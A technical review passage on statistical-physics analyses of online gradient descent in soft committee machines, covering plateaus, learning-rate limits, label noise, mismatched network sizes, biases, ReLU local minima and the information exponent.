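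Rattray and Saad derived equations for the overlaps under this rule and compared it with ordinary gradient descent, using the best learning rate schedule for each. Their results were:

- In the limit of small learning rates the plateau disappears completely for natural gradient descent, while it still dominates training for ordinary gradient descent.
- At the best learning rates a plateau remains, because the inverse matrix also magnifies the noise from single examples. The escape time grows as $K^2$ instead of $K^{8/3}$.
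- A two-unit student learning from a one-unit teacher showed no obvious plateau. With two or three teacher units it had one, but still learned much faster than with ordinary gradient descent, whose performance was similar for all three teachers.
- The remaining plateau still seems to lengthen with the logarithm of $N$. Rattray and Saad saw this when they reduced the initial overlaps from values typical of a million inputs to values typical of $10^{12}$.

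For two student and two teacher units, natural gradient descent came close to the locally optimal rule, which needs detailed information about the teacher. However, natural gradient descent requires the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which depends on the distribution of the inputs. Computing this inverse takes about $N^2$ operations for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. For other inputs, Rattray and Saad, in *Transients and Asymptotics of Natural Gradient Learning*, were unsure whether it could be computed efficiently. Saad describes a method that estimates the inverse during training, which clearly beat ordinary gradient descent but was sensitive to the choice of its parameters. The learning rate is also difficult to choose, because the best value falls as $K^{-2}$ on the plateau but, without label noise, only as $K^{-1}$ afterwards.

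## The end of training: learning rate, label noise and networks of unequal size

Once the hidden units have specialised, each student vector lies close to one teacher vector, and we can linearise the equations around the final state. The loss falls to zero only if the student has enough units, the labels are free of noise and the learning rate is small enough. Otherwise it levels off at a value that the equations predict.

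### Convergence when student and teacher have the same size

Number the student units so that unit $i$ specialises on teacher unit $i$, and write $\mathbf J_i=\mathbf B_i+\mathbf d_i$, where $\mathbf d_i$ is the remaining error in the weights. Part of $\mathbf d_i$ lies in the space that the teacher vectors span. The rest lies in the many input directions that are irrelevant to the teacher, and for this part the loss is

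$$\epsilon_g\approx\frac12\sum_{i,k}A_{ik}\,\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf d_k,\qquad A_{ik}=\mathbb E[g'(y_i)g'(y_k)].$$

For an isotropic teacher, $A_{ii}=2/(\sqrt3\pi)\approx0.368$, and $A_{ik}=1/\pi\approx0.318$ for two different units. Because these values are close, opposite errors in two units nearly cancel in the output, so gradient descent corrects them slowly.

In the realisable case Saad and Solla linearise the full equations, including the $\eta^2$ term, and obtain four eigenvalues, of which two control the convergence:

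- $\lambda_2$ is the rate at which the error inside the teacher's space decays. It is proportional to $\eta$ and always negative. For three units it is $-0.044\,\eta$, and it belongs to a pattern in which each student vector is slightly too short or too long and small overlaps with the other teacher vectors partly make up for it.
- $\lambda_1$ is the rate for the squared length of the error outside the teacher's space. It starts as $-0.098\,\eta$ at small learning rates, but the $\eta^2$ term bends the curve upwards until it crosses zero.

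The loss is quadratic in the weight errors, so its two parts decay as $e^{2\lambda_2\alpha}$ and $e^{\lambda_1\alpha}$, and the slower one eventually dominates. At small learning rates, the slower part is $e^{2\lambda_2\alpha}$. With three units and $\eta=0.1$, the loss then shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 115 units of $\alpha$.

A simple balance gives the learning rate at which $\lambda_1$ reaches zero. Suppose that the outside parts of the errors are uncorrelated between units and each have squared length $D$. In one unit of $\alpha$, gradient descent removes $4\eta D/(\sqrt3\pi)$ from $D$. The random steps add $\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_i^2]$, which is proportional to $D$ as well, because the student's errors on single examples come from the same weight errors:

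$$\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_i^2]=\frac{4\eta^2}{\pi^2}\left(\frac1{\sqrt5}+\frac{K-1}{3}\right)D .$$

The two are equal at

$$\eta_{\max}\approx\frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{K-1+3/\sqrt5},$$

which is the formula that Goldt and colleagues print. Above this rate every correction adds more error than it removes, and the student never reaches the teacher.

Saad and Solla state the result to first order in $1/K$, with a clumsy fraction:

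$$\eta_{\max}=\frac\pi K\,\frac{75-42\sqrt3}{25\sqrt3-42}.$$

The numerator is $\sqrt3$ times the denominator, so $\eta_{\max}=\sqrt3\pi/K\approx5.44/K$, which agrees with the balance for large $K$. For three units the first-order formula gives 1.81 and the longer one gives 1.63. The eigenvalue crosses zero at $\eta\approx1.62$, slightly lower because the errors of different units are correlated. For a single unit the longer formula is exact and gives 4.06.

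Saad and Solla take the best learning rate to be the one at which $\lambda_1=2\lambda_2$, so that both parts of the loss decay equally fast. For three units this happens at $\eta=0.92$, where the loss falls by a factor of $e$ every 12.5 units of $\alpha$. The condition gives exactly the fastest decay for one unit, but for three it gives a slightly low learning rate, because $|\lambda_1|$ keeps growing above $\eta=0.92$. The decay is fastest near $\eta=1.3$, with a factor of $e$ every 10.4 units of $\alpha$, but this rate is closer to $\eta_{\max}$.

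### A student with too few units

A student with $K<M$ units cannot copy the whole teacher. Saad and Solla find that each student unit still specialises on one teacher unit, which leaves $M-K$ teacher units without a partner. Each student vector also keeps a sizeable overlap $U$ with every unmatched teacher vector and a small overlap $S$ with the teacher vectors that other student units imitate. With $R$ for the overlap with its own teacher vector, multiplying out the dot products gives

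$$Q=R^2+(K-1)S^2+(M-K)U^2,\qquad C=2RS+(K-2)S^2+(M-K)U^2$$

for the squared lengths and for the overlaps between student units. (In some electronic copies of the conference paper the last plus sign in $C$ appears as an equals sign, which makes no sense.)

The overlap $U$ is close to $1/K$. A student unit's linear response to an unmatched activation $y_n$ is then about $1/K$ of a teacher unit's, and the $K$ responses add up to the full linear part. What remains is the nonlinear part, which needs a unit of its own. Each unmatched teacher unit therefore adds the same loss as a teacher unit on the plateau of a very wide network, and to leading order the final loss is

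$$\epsilon_g^*\approx(M-K)\,\frac{\pi-3}{6\pi}\approx0.0075\,(M-K).$$

Saad and Solla's formula adds two corrections:

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{M-K}{24\pi K^2}\Big[4K^2(\pi-3)+4K(2\sqrt3-3)+1\Big].$$

The middle term arises because the student units' linear response is also used to approximate the unmatched teacher units. Each student unit's slope depends on its activation, so this response fluctuates from input to input. For three student units and four teacher units, the expansion gives a loss of 0.0172. Inserting Saad and Solla's approximate overlaps ($R\approx0.93$, $S\approx0.03$, $U\approx0.31$) into the exact loss formula gives 0.0139. The best student's loss can be no higher than this, so the expansion is crude for such small networks.

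The result is different if the student can also train its output weights, the factors by which it multiplies its hidden units before adding them up. For erf units and an isotropic teacher, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* that the loss has critical points at which some student units copy one teacher unit each and others average a group of teacher units. The one with the lowest loss has $K-1$ copies and one unit that averages the remaining $\ell=M-K+1$ teacher units.

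That averaging unit does what the whole student does on the symmetric plateau. A plateau student for $\ell$ teacher units consists of $\ell$ identical units, and a single unit with output weight $\ell$ computes the same function. The final loss is therefore the plateau loss for $\ell$ units, for example 0.044 with three student units and eight teacher units. (Şimşek and colleagues omit the factor ½, so their values are twice as large.)

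In their simulations, gradient flow always reached this solution when $K/M$ was below about 0.46. Above about 0.6, it always ended at a point where every student unit roughly copies a different teacher unit, as in Saad and Solla's solution. In between, the outcome depended on the random start. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes an example with two erf units and a one-dimensional target, where the loss is lowest at infinitely large output weights. There, the two units together behave like an erf and its derivative. SGD easily finds the entrance to the flat channel that leads there but soon gets stuck in it.

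### Label noise

So far the teacher's labels have been exact. Suppose instead that each label includes independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ (not the square of the student's output). The student can then no longer match every label, even with perfect weights. The noise adds the term $\eta^2\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[g'(x_i)g'(x_k)]$ to the equation for $Q_{ik}$, and near the end of training this term is $\eta^2\sigma^2A_{ik}$.

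For small $\eta$ the final loss follows in two lines. Let $G_{ik}=\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf d_k$. Gradient descent shrinks $G$ at the rate $\eta(AG+GA)$, and the noise adds $\eta^2\sigma^2A$. The two balance when

$$G_{ii}=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}2,\qquad G_{ik}=0\ \text{ for } i\neq k.$$

Putting this into the loss leaves only the diagonal of $A$:

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\sum_i\mathbb E[g'(x_i)^2]=\frac{\eta\sigma^2K}{2\sqrt3\,\pi}.$$

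Saad and Solla give the same result in their paper on noise and regularizers. With three units, $\eta=0.2$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the loss ends at 0.0055, about a quarter of its plateau value.

According to the sum in the middle, each hidden unit adds to the final loss in proportion to its average squared slope, because random errors in a unit's weights change its output more where its curve is steep. The result is this simple because the noise is strongest in exactly the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) uses this property for a normalised soft committee machine trained on batches of examples. It also measures the error of the small-step approximation. In runs with 16 examples per step, the average squared gradient was 16–80% above the continuous-time value. For a single unit, Goldt and colleagues give a formula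 for the final loss at any $\eta$. The loss is a third higher than the small-$\eta$ value at $\eta=1$ and diverges at $\eta_{\max}$.

Label noise also affects the symmetric plateau earlier in training. Saad and Solla found that a little noise shortens the plateau by making the differences between units grow faster, while a lot of noise lengthens it.

They also considered noise added to the activation of each teacher hidden unit before the erf. Averaged over this noise, a teacher unit's output is $g(y_n/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, so the student learns vectors that are too short by the factor $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and its loss against the noiseless teacher stays above zero even as $\eta$ goes to zero.

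### Lowering the learning rate

With label noise, the final loss is proportional to $\eta$. When the student has fewer hidden units than the teacher ($K<M$), its unavoidable errors on single examples act much like label noise, and Saad and Solla find that its final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to both $\eta$ and $M-K$. In both cases the learning rate must go to zero for the loss to reach its minimum, but not too early, because the plateau lasts longer at small rates.

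Saad and Solla therefore keep the rate constant until specialisation has begun, at time $\alpha_0$, and then let it decay as

$$\eta(\alpha)=\frac{\eta_0}{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^z}.$$

Convergence requires $0<z\le1$. They report that the loss decays fastest at $z=1/2$ when the student is too small. They also found this exponent numerically for three student units with noisy labels, $\eta_0=0.7$ and $\alpha_0=4000$, but noted that a rigorous justification was missing.

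For the noisy case Leen, Schottky and Saad, in *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, solved the late equations and came to a different conclusion. If the rate decays as $\eta_0/\alpha^p$ with $p<1$, the loss eventually decays as $1/\alpha^p$ too. The best exponent is therefore 1, but only if the prefactor is large enough. For two or more units it has to exceed

$$\eta_0^{\rm crit}=\frac{\pi}{4\left(\frac1{\sqrt3}-\frac12\right)}\approx10.2 .$$

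The threshold comes from the slow direction in which the errors of two units nearly cancel. If the prefactor is below the threshold, the learning rate vanishes before gradient descent has corrected these errors.

This explains the earlier result. With $\eta_0=0.7$ and $z=1$ the loss falls only as $\alpha^{-0.07}$, so training ten times as long lowers it by 15%. At that prefactor $z=1/2$ looks much better, but $z=1$ with a prefactor above the threshold eventually gives a lower loss than either. The best prefactor is 2.7 for a single unit and about 13 for any larger number of units. Since 13 is far above $\eta_{\max}$, the $1/\alpha$ schedule can only take over from a constant rate some way into training. Leen, Schottky and Saad (1999) extended the late-time solution to other schedules in *Optimal asymptotic learning rate*. It is less clear how much the schedule matters in practice, since they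 had noted in an earlier paper that networks often take prohibitively long to reach this regime.

For one unit, the squared weight error $G$ changes at a rate proportional to $-2\eta G+\eta^2\sigma^2$, so it falls fastest at $\eta=G/\sigma^2$. After long training at a constant rate $\eta$, $G$ equals $\eta\sigma^2/2$, so the best schedule from there halves the learning rate at once and then decays it as $1/\alpha$. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives a schedule of the same shape, a sudden halving and then a $1/t$ decay, from a toy model of a noisy valley in the loss, and notes that the jump conflicts with the smooth schedules in common use.

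Schedules that start with a constant rate can also be optimal in other models. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) solves for the optimal schedule in a random feature model, a network whose first layer stays at its random initial values. For hard tasks, this schedule holds the rate at the largest stable value for most of training and then lowers it quickly. The model has no specialisation, so the reason for the high early rate differs from Saad and Solla's.

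### A student with surplus units

Suppose that $K>M$, the labels are noisy and only the first layer is trained. Let $L=K-M$ be the number of surplus units. Without noise, their weight vectors shrink to zero and the units add no error. With noise, the vectors can't stay at zero because each noisy label pushes them away.

The rule for the final loss covers this case as well. A matched unit has an average squared slope of $2/(\sqrt3\pi)$. A surplus unit with nearly zero weights always sits at the steepest point of its curve, where the squared slope is $2/\pi$. Adding up the contributions gives the formula of Goldt and colleagues for small learning rates:

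$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(L+\frac M{\sqrt3}\right).$$

A surplus unit thus adds $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times as much to the loss as a useful one.

For a teacher with two hidden units, a student with five, $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the prefactor is $10^{-4}\times0.05/(2\pi)=7.96\times10^{-7}$ and the bracket is $3+1.155=4.155$, so the final loss is about $3.3\times10^{-6}$. A student with two units would end at $9.2\times10^{-7}$. The three extra units make the final loss 3.6 times as large, although the larger network can represent every function the smaller one can.

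Goldt and colleagues confirmed the formula with single runs of SGD at $N=784$ and tried several remedies:

- With $\eta=1/K$, the loss still rises with the number of surplus units and then levels off. The formula gives $\sigma^2/2\pi$ for the limit, whatever the size of the teacher.
- Averaging the gradient over several fresh examples per step lowers the loss up to a certain batch size, but the student with $K=M$ remains the best.
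- Weight decay did not help here either.

The growth of the loss with $L$ does not depend on specialisation. For linear units, whose slope is 1 everywhere, the loss at small $\eta$ is $\eta\sigma^2(L+M)/4$, and in simulations with ReLU units it also grows in proportion to $\eta\sigma^2L$. ReLU students use their units differently, since every unit keeps some overlap with the teacher.

### When the student can share out the work

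The surplus units stay idle because the output weights are fixed, so two student units that both copied the same teacher unit would count it twice. With the rescaled output of Richert and colleagues, two student units, for example, can each supply half of one teacher unit. When there are two teacher units and four student units, two student units align with each teacher unit.

A student with more units than its teacher converges more slowly. Two student units that share a teacher unit can move by $+\lambda$ and $-\lambda$ along the same direction without changing their summed output to first order. The remaining output error is of order $\lambda^2$, the loss of order $\lambda^4$ and its gradient of order $\lambda^3$. Solving $d\lambda/d\alpha\propto-\lambda^3$ gives $\lambda\propto\alpha^{-1/2}$, so without noise the loss falls as $1/\alpha^2$, whereas a student of matching size converges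 exponentially. With label noise, the larger student reaches a lower final loss, which fell roughly as $1/K$ in the numerical solutions of Richert and colleagues for $K=2$, 4 and 6.

Training the output weights produces the same division of labour without rescaling. Goldt and colleagues gave all teacher units the same output weight $v^*$ and trained both layers of the student. In a run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other, and the output weights in each group added up to roughly $v^*$. The final loss now decreased with every additional unit. For one teacher unit and a small learning rate it is

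$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\eta\,(\sigma v^*)^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K},$$

so a student with ten units ends with a tenth of the loss of a student with one.

Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution and describe it as an average over several estimates of the same teacher unit. The equations suggest a plainer explanation. With output weights $v_i$ the rule for the final loss becomes

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}4\sum_iv_i^2\,\mathbb E[g'(x_i)^2].$$

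Splitting a teacher unit's weight $v^*$ evenly over $Z$ student units reduces the sum of squared output weights from $v^{*2}$ to $v^{*2}/Z$. These units receive the same input and the same noisy label, so the noise pushes them all in the same direction and averaging them does not cancel it. Instead, each unit takes smaller steps because its output weight is smaller. Near the end of training, a student the same size as the teacher with a learning rate $Z$ times lower would reach the same loss at the same speed.

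Large students do not always reach an even split of their units among the teacher units. Goldt and colleagues saw some of them stall on long plateaus with an uneven split. Every split gives zero loss without label noise, and with noise the even split has only a slightly lower loss than the others. With four student units and two teacher units, the loss of a three-to-one split is a third higher than that of a two-to-two split, but both are tiny.

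When both layers learn, linear and ReLU networks do not show the $1/K$ improvement, and their final loss stays constant as the student grows. Goldt and colleagues suggest that this is because these students do not specialise. For linear networks, the constant loss can also be explained directly. The two layers grow in step from small initial weights, so the sum of the squared output weights depends on the size of the teacher's function and not on $K$. A linear student with its output weights fixed at $1/K$ reaches a lower loss. Its final weights are also a fixed point when both layers learn, but SGD with small random initial weights does not reach it.

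In *Learning dynamics on different timescales*, Endres and Riegler (1999) analysed a one-unit student with a trainable output weight and found that the first layer's largest stable learning rate does not depend on the second layer's learning rate. They could therefore speed up convergence by making the second layer's steps about $N$ times larger than usual.

Label noise can improve the solution in other settings. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that deliberately adding label noise moves training out of the lazy regime, in which the weights barely change, into one where the network learns features and reaches sparser solutions. In the soft committee machine with isotropic teachers, the student already has to learn the teacher's directions, so label noise can improve the solution less.

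If shared noise is the problem, training the units on different examples should help. Dropout does this by switching off each hidden unit at random at every step. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) adds dropout to the equations for the overlaps. The main example has two student units, one teacher unit, noise of $\sigma=0.3$ and a learning rate of 1. With each unit active on 68% of the steps, the student vectors aligned less well with the teacher than without dropout, but their errors in irrelevant directions were much less correlated, and the loss at $\alpha=5$ was clearly lower.

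They also derived the best activation probability for the first stage of training in closed form. In this example it is 91% without label noise and 77% with $\sigma=0.3$, so more dropout is best when the labels are noisier. Too much dropout is harmful when student and teacher have the same size, because the symmetric plateau becomes stable below a critical activation probability and the units never specialise.

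## Other activation functions and hidden-unit biases

Saad and Solla's calculations assume that every hidden unit uses erf and has no bias. Later work replaced each assumption in turn. The symmetric plateau and specialisation still occur after either change, but the student no longer reliably converges to the teacher, and some of the averages no longer have a closed form.

### Adjustable biases

A bias $b_i$ shifts a hidden unit's curve sideways, so the unit outputs $g(x_i-b_i)$. Without biases, an erf network's output changes sign when its input does, so it cannot learn a function that gives the same answer for $\boldsymbol\xi$ and $-\boldsymbol\xi$. With biases and enough hidden units, a soft committee machine can approximate any continuous function. West and Saad therefore considered the lack of biases a more severe restriction than the fixed output weights.

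With hidden-unit biases, the terms linear in $\eta$ keep their closed form, but the loss and the $\eta^2$ terms each require a numerical integral. As a result, West and Saad could solve the full equations accurately only for up to about five student units.

West and Saad's main example has two student units and two perpendicular teacher vectors of length one, with teacher biases of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. The student's biases start at 0 and 0.5, the squared lengths of its weight vectors at 0.1 and 0.2, and its other overlaps at no more than about $10^{-12}$. They used a learning rate of 2, which corresponds to $\eta=1$ here because they divide the network's output by $\sqrt K$. The student with biases left the plateau almost immediately, whereas a student without biases, learning from a teacher without biases, spent most of its training there.

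This happens because the teacher units no longer respond equally. A teacher unit with a bias of $+0.1$ has its steepest point slightly to the right of zero, so for positive activations it is steeper than one with a bias of $-0.1$. A student unit with a positive bias is also steeper there, so it learns mostly from inputs on which the positive-bias teacher unit responds more strongly, and its overlap with that unit grows faster. A student unit with a negative bias moves towards the other teacher unit.

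The biases thus steadily push the network towards specialisation. For small learning rates, the equations suggest that this push has the same effect as an initial overlap difference of about 0.02. The plateau then lasts roughly $25/\eta$ units of $\alpha$ instead of $385/\eta$. However, a network with 784 inputs already starts with random overlaps of about 0.04, so teacher biases this small would shorten its plateau much less.

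The student's own biases must also differ at the start. When both began at zero, the run was almost indistinguishable from one without biases.

### Students that never specialise

Unequal initial student biases can prevent learning when the teacher units have equal biases. West and Saad trained a two-unit student on a two-unit teacher without biases, again at $\eta=1$ and with one student bias starting at 0. If the other started above about 0.4, the student never learned the teacher, although the task was realisable and the labels were noise-free. It ended with two nearly parallel weight vectors, equal overlaps with both teacher vectors, and large biases of opposite sign.

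The equations for small learning rates suggest how this trap works. Two parallel erf units with biases $+b$ and $-b$ produce almost the same combined output as two unbiased units with slightly shorter vectors. With $b=0.5$, the outputs differ by less than 0.01 for more than 99% of inputs, so the gradient pulling the biases back together is very weak. The different biases also make it harder for the units to specialise. Because the units are steep in different places, the changes in output no longer cancel when their vectors move apart in opposite directions. Specialisation stops growing at $b\approx0.53$, when the biases differ by about 1.06.

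A smaller initial difference was enough in West and Saad's runs, probably because the biases drifted further apart during the long plateau. West and Saad describe a race between this drift and specialisation.

The trap disappears when the teacher's biases are far enough apart, beyond about $\pm0.17$ in the two-unit case. Larger networks have more such traps. West and Saad concluded that no simple way of choosing the initial biases suits every task, because spreading them out helps with one kind of teacher and can prevent learning with another.

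### ReLU units

The ReLU, $g(x)=\max(0,x)$, is half a straight line plus half an absolute value:

$$g(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x| .$$

It has a linear part, like erf, but the rest is even instead of odd. The averages needed for the loss and for the terms linear in $\eta$ have closed forms:

$$\mathbb E[g(u)g(v)]=\frac1{2\pi}\left[\sqrt{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}+C_{12}\arccos\frac{-C_{12}}{\sqrt{C_{11}C_{22}}}\right],$$

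$$I_3=\frac1{2\pi}\left[C_{23}\arccos\frac{-C_{13}}{\sqrt{C_{11}C_{33}}}+\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}}\sqrt{C_{11}C_{33}-C_{13}^2}\right].$$

No comparably simple formula is available for the four-variable average $I_4$. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, therefore included the $\eta^2$ term only for one student unit and one teacher unit, and took the limit of small learning rates for larger networks. Their simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 inputs agreed well with the equations.

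A two-unit ReLU student learning from a two-unit teacher goes through the same stages as an erf student. It reaches a plateau where all student–teacher overlaps are about 0.52, and then each student unit specialises. The table compares the two cases for small learning rates.

| Two student and two teacher units | erf | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the teacher's output | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Share of that variance from the linear part | 95.5% | 73% |
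| Student–teacher overlap on the plateau | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Loss on the plateau | 0.012 | 0.074 |
| Growth rate of specialisation | $0.066\,\eta$ | $0.24\,\eta$ |

The ReLU plateau is higher because a larger share of the teacher's output is nonlinear. Erf units become identical on the plateau, but the two ReLU units keep opposite components in an irrelevant direction, which smooth the kink in their summed output. If the ReLU units were identical, the loss would be 0.089 instead of 0.074.

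The student also escapes the plateau 3.6 times faster. Specialisation grows at the rate $\eta\,\mathbb E[g''(x_i)g''(y_n)]$, as with erf. A ReLU's second derivative is a delta function at zero, so the average is the joint probability density of $x_i$ and $y_n$ at zero, which is $1/(2\pi\sqrt{Q-R^2})\approx0.24$ on the plateau. Citton and colleagues compared students learning from graded teachers and also found a later transition for erf than for ReLU or GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

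ReLU and erf students can use their hidden units differently when the student has more of them than the teacher. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weight vector by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so two units whose weight vectors point in the same direction can together match the output of one. With three student units and two teacher units, Straat and Biehl found that one ReLU student unit copied the first teacher unit, while the other two each produced about half of the second's output. With erf, the extra unit's weight vector shrank to zero. Both students reached zero loss.

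With two student units and three teacher units, one ReLU student unit mainly copied one teacher unit, and the other averaged the remaining two teacher units, with an overlap of 0.94 with each. Erf students need trainable output weights to combine copying and averaging in this way, because lengthening an erf unit's weight vector makes its output saturate.

### Large learning rates and mismatched activations

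Citton and colleagues later included the $\eta^2$ term for ReLU by expanding $I_4$ in Hermite polynomials. The expansion has six nested sums, one for each pair of the four variables, and they kept terms up to order ten. At $\eta=1$, the resulting curves matched the average of ten simulations with 1,000 inputs very closely.

For a two-unit student and teacher vectors of squared length 1 and 2, the trend towards shorter and higher plateaus continues up to $\eta\approx1.2175$. Beyond that they found two other regimes:

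- Up to about 1.2575, the loss rises for a while during training before it falls again. Citton and colleagues did not see this with S-shaped units.
- Above 1.2575, the student's vectors and its loss grow without limit.

An erf student's vectors can also grow without limit, but its loss stays bounded because each unit's output lies between $-1$ and $1$. A single ReLU unit becomes unstable at $\eta=2$, compared with 4.06 for a single erf unit.

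The Hermite method also works when student and teacher use different activation functions. In their earlier paper, Citton and colleagues trained several students on a ReLU teacher, and the erf student levelled off at a higher loss than students with ReLU-like units. Without biases, an erf student's output is an odd function of the input, so it cannot reproduce the absolute-value part of the teacher's output. For teacher vectors of squared length 1 and 2, its loss is therefore at least 0.60.

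### Local minima in ReLU networks

An erf student with as many hidden units as the teacher normally reaches zero loss if the teacher is isotropic and the learning rate is small, but a ReLU student often does not. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* integrates the equations without the $\eta^2$ term for a teacher with 17 perpendicular units, starting from 10,000 random initial states. With 17 student units, 13% of the runs reached zero loss. The others stopped at distinct loss levels, corresponding to the number of student units that point in the opposite direction to a teacher unit.

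Such an anti-aligned unit can persist because ReLU satisfies $g(-y)=g(y)-y$. A unit pointing along $-\mathbf B_n$ therefore has the correct absolute-value part, and only its linear part is wrong. The other student units can largely supply the missing $y_n$ by adjusting their vectors slightly, after which no gradient remains to turn the anti-aligned unit around.

| Anti-aligned units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
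|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero loss) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

One extra unit removes every state with a single anti-aligned unit, but states with two or more anti-aligned units can survive. The exact percentages are uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper gives success rates of 64% with 18 units and 78% with 19. When student and teacher had the same size, training the output weights as well left the success rate at 13%.

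In the paper's runs with 12 student and 12 teacher units and fixed-length student vectors, a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs again produced anti-aligned units. Erf students also reached several local minima, but none contained anti-aligned units. The erf comparison used only a few random starts, so it cannot rule out rare exceptions.

There is still good reason to expect the difference, because an erf unit pointing the wrong way has the wrong sign in both its linear and nonlinear parts, so the other units cannot repair it with a linear correction. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* finds the same contrast in very wide networks. For ReLU, the leading nonlinear signal changes a small overlap $\omega$ at a rate proportional to $\omega^3$, which makes negative overlaps more negative. For erf and tanh, the rate is proportional to $\omega^2$, which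 is positive whatever the sign of $\omega$. Some tanh units temporarily become anti-aligned with each other, but all eventually align correctly.

The activation function also affects how students specialise when trained to equilibrium on a fixed set of examples. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, find that specialisation sets in continuously for ReLU units but abruptly for S-shaped units.

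### The information exponent

For a target with a single hidden unit, the activation function determines how long the student takes to find the right direction at all. Suppose that the target is $h(\mathbf B\cdot\boldsymbol\xi)$ with $\mathbf B$ of length one, and that the student is $h(\mathbf J\cdot\boldsymbol\xi)$ with $\mathbf J$ kept at length one. The Hermite expansion splits $h$ into parts of degree $\ell$ with variances $v_\ell$, and the loss depends only on the overlap $R=\mathbf J\cdot\mathbf B$:

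$$\epsilon_g=\sum_{\ell\ge1}v_\ell\,(1-R^\ell).$$

The information exponent $k$ is the lowest degree $\ell\geq1$ with $v_\ell\neq0$. A random student starts with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt N$, where the part of degree $k$ dominates. In the limit of small learning rates,

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}\approx\eta\,k\,v_k\,R^{k-1}.$$

If $k=1$, the right-hand side is a constant and the overlap starts to grow immediately. If $k=2$, the overlap grows exponentially from $1/\sqrt N$, which takes a time proportional to $\log N$. If $k\ge3$, the initial growth is much slower and takes a time proportional to $N^{(k-2)/2}$.

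Noise slows learning further in the last case. Each example also moves $\mathbf J$ in irrelevant directions, and restoring its length to one shrinks $R$ by a fraction of order $\eta^2/N$, while the signal increases $R$ by a fraction of order $\eta R^{k-2}/N$. $R$ therefore grows only if $\eta$ is smaller than about $R^{k-2}$, which is about $N^{-(k-2)/2}$ at the start. With a learning rate this small, the student needs $\alpha$ of order $N^{k-2}$, or about $N^{k-1}$ examples.

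Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, these counts are necessary and sufficient for online SGD with vectors of fixed length. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound to standard SGD.

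| Exponent $k$ | Example of $h(x)$ | Number of examples | For $N=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | erf, ReLU | $N$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $x^2$, $\lvert x\rvert$ | $N\log N$ | 7,000 |
| 3 | erf minus its linear part | $N^2$ | 1 million |
| 4 | $x^2e^{-x^2}$ | $N^3$ | 1 billion |

The last column leaves out constant factors, which can be large. Ben Arous and colleagues also showed that for $k\ge2$ the student uses nearly all its examples to reach a noticeable overlap with the teacher. After that it needs only about $N$ more.

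Erf has a linear part with variance $1/\pi$, so its information exponent is 1. The loss of a unit-length student slopes downwards at zero overlap, so even a student perpendicular to the teacher starts to learn. Subtracting the linear part removes this slope. For a purely cubic target, $h(x)=(x^3-3x)/\sqrt6$, raising the overlap from $1/\sqrt N$ to 0.5 takes $\eta\alpha\approx9$ with 784 inputs and about 93 with 78,400. For a linear target it takes about 0.5 in both cases.

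A quadratic activation function lies in between. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) notes that zero overlap is a fixed point for such networks, and that the student leaves it only because its random initial overlaps are not exactly zero. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) describes a plateau of length $\log N$ followed by a sharp drop in the loss.

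This plateau differs from Saad and Solla's, which begins only after the student has learned the linear part. By then the overlaps are no longer tiny, so specialisation grows exponentially even though the cubic part drives it.

In networks whose width grows with $N$, the overlaps on the plateau are only of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the degree of the nonlinear part matters again. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* estimates that specialisation then takes about $K^3$ examples for tanh and $K^4$ for ReLU, up to logarithmic factors. S-shaped units therefore specialise faster in very wide networks, although ReLU units are faster in the two-unit case.

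The information exponent applies to online SGD on the squared error, and other methods can need fewer examples. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) cites a result that smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples needed to about $N^{k/2}$ for $k\ge2$. Transforming the labels before training can reduce it further. For example, squaring the labels of the cubic target produces a target with a quadratic part, which lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.

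The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any such transformation can achieve. For polynomials of any degree, it is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that SGD on a two-layer network can also learn from a number of examples that depends on the generative exponent instead of the information exponent.

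## Correlated inputs and reused training examples

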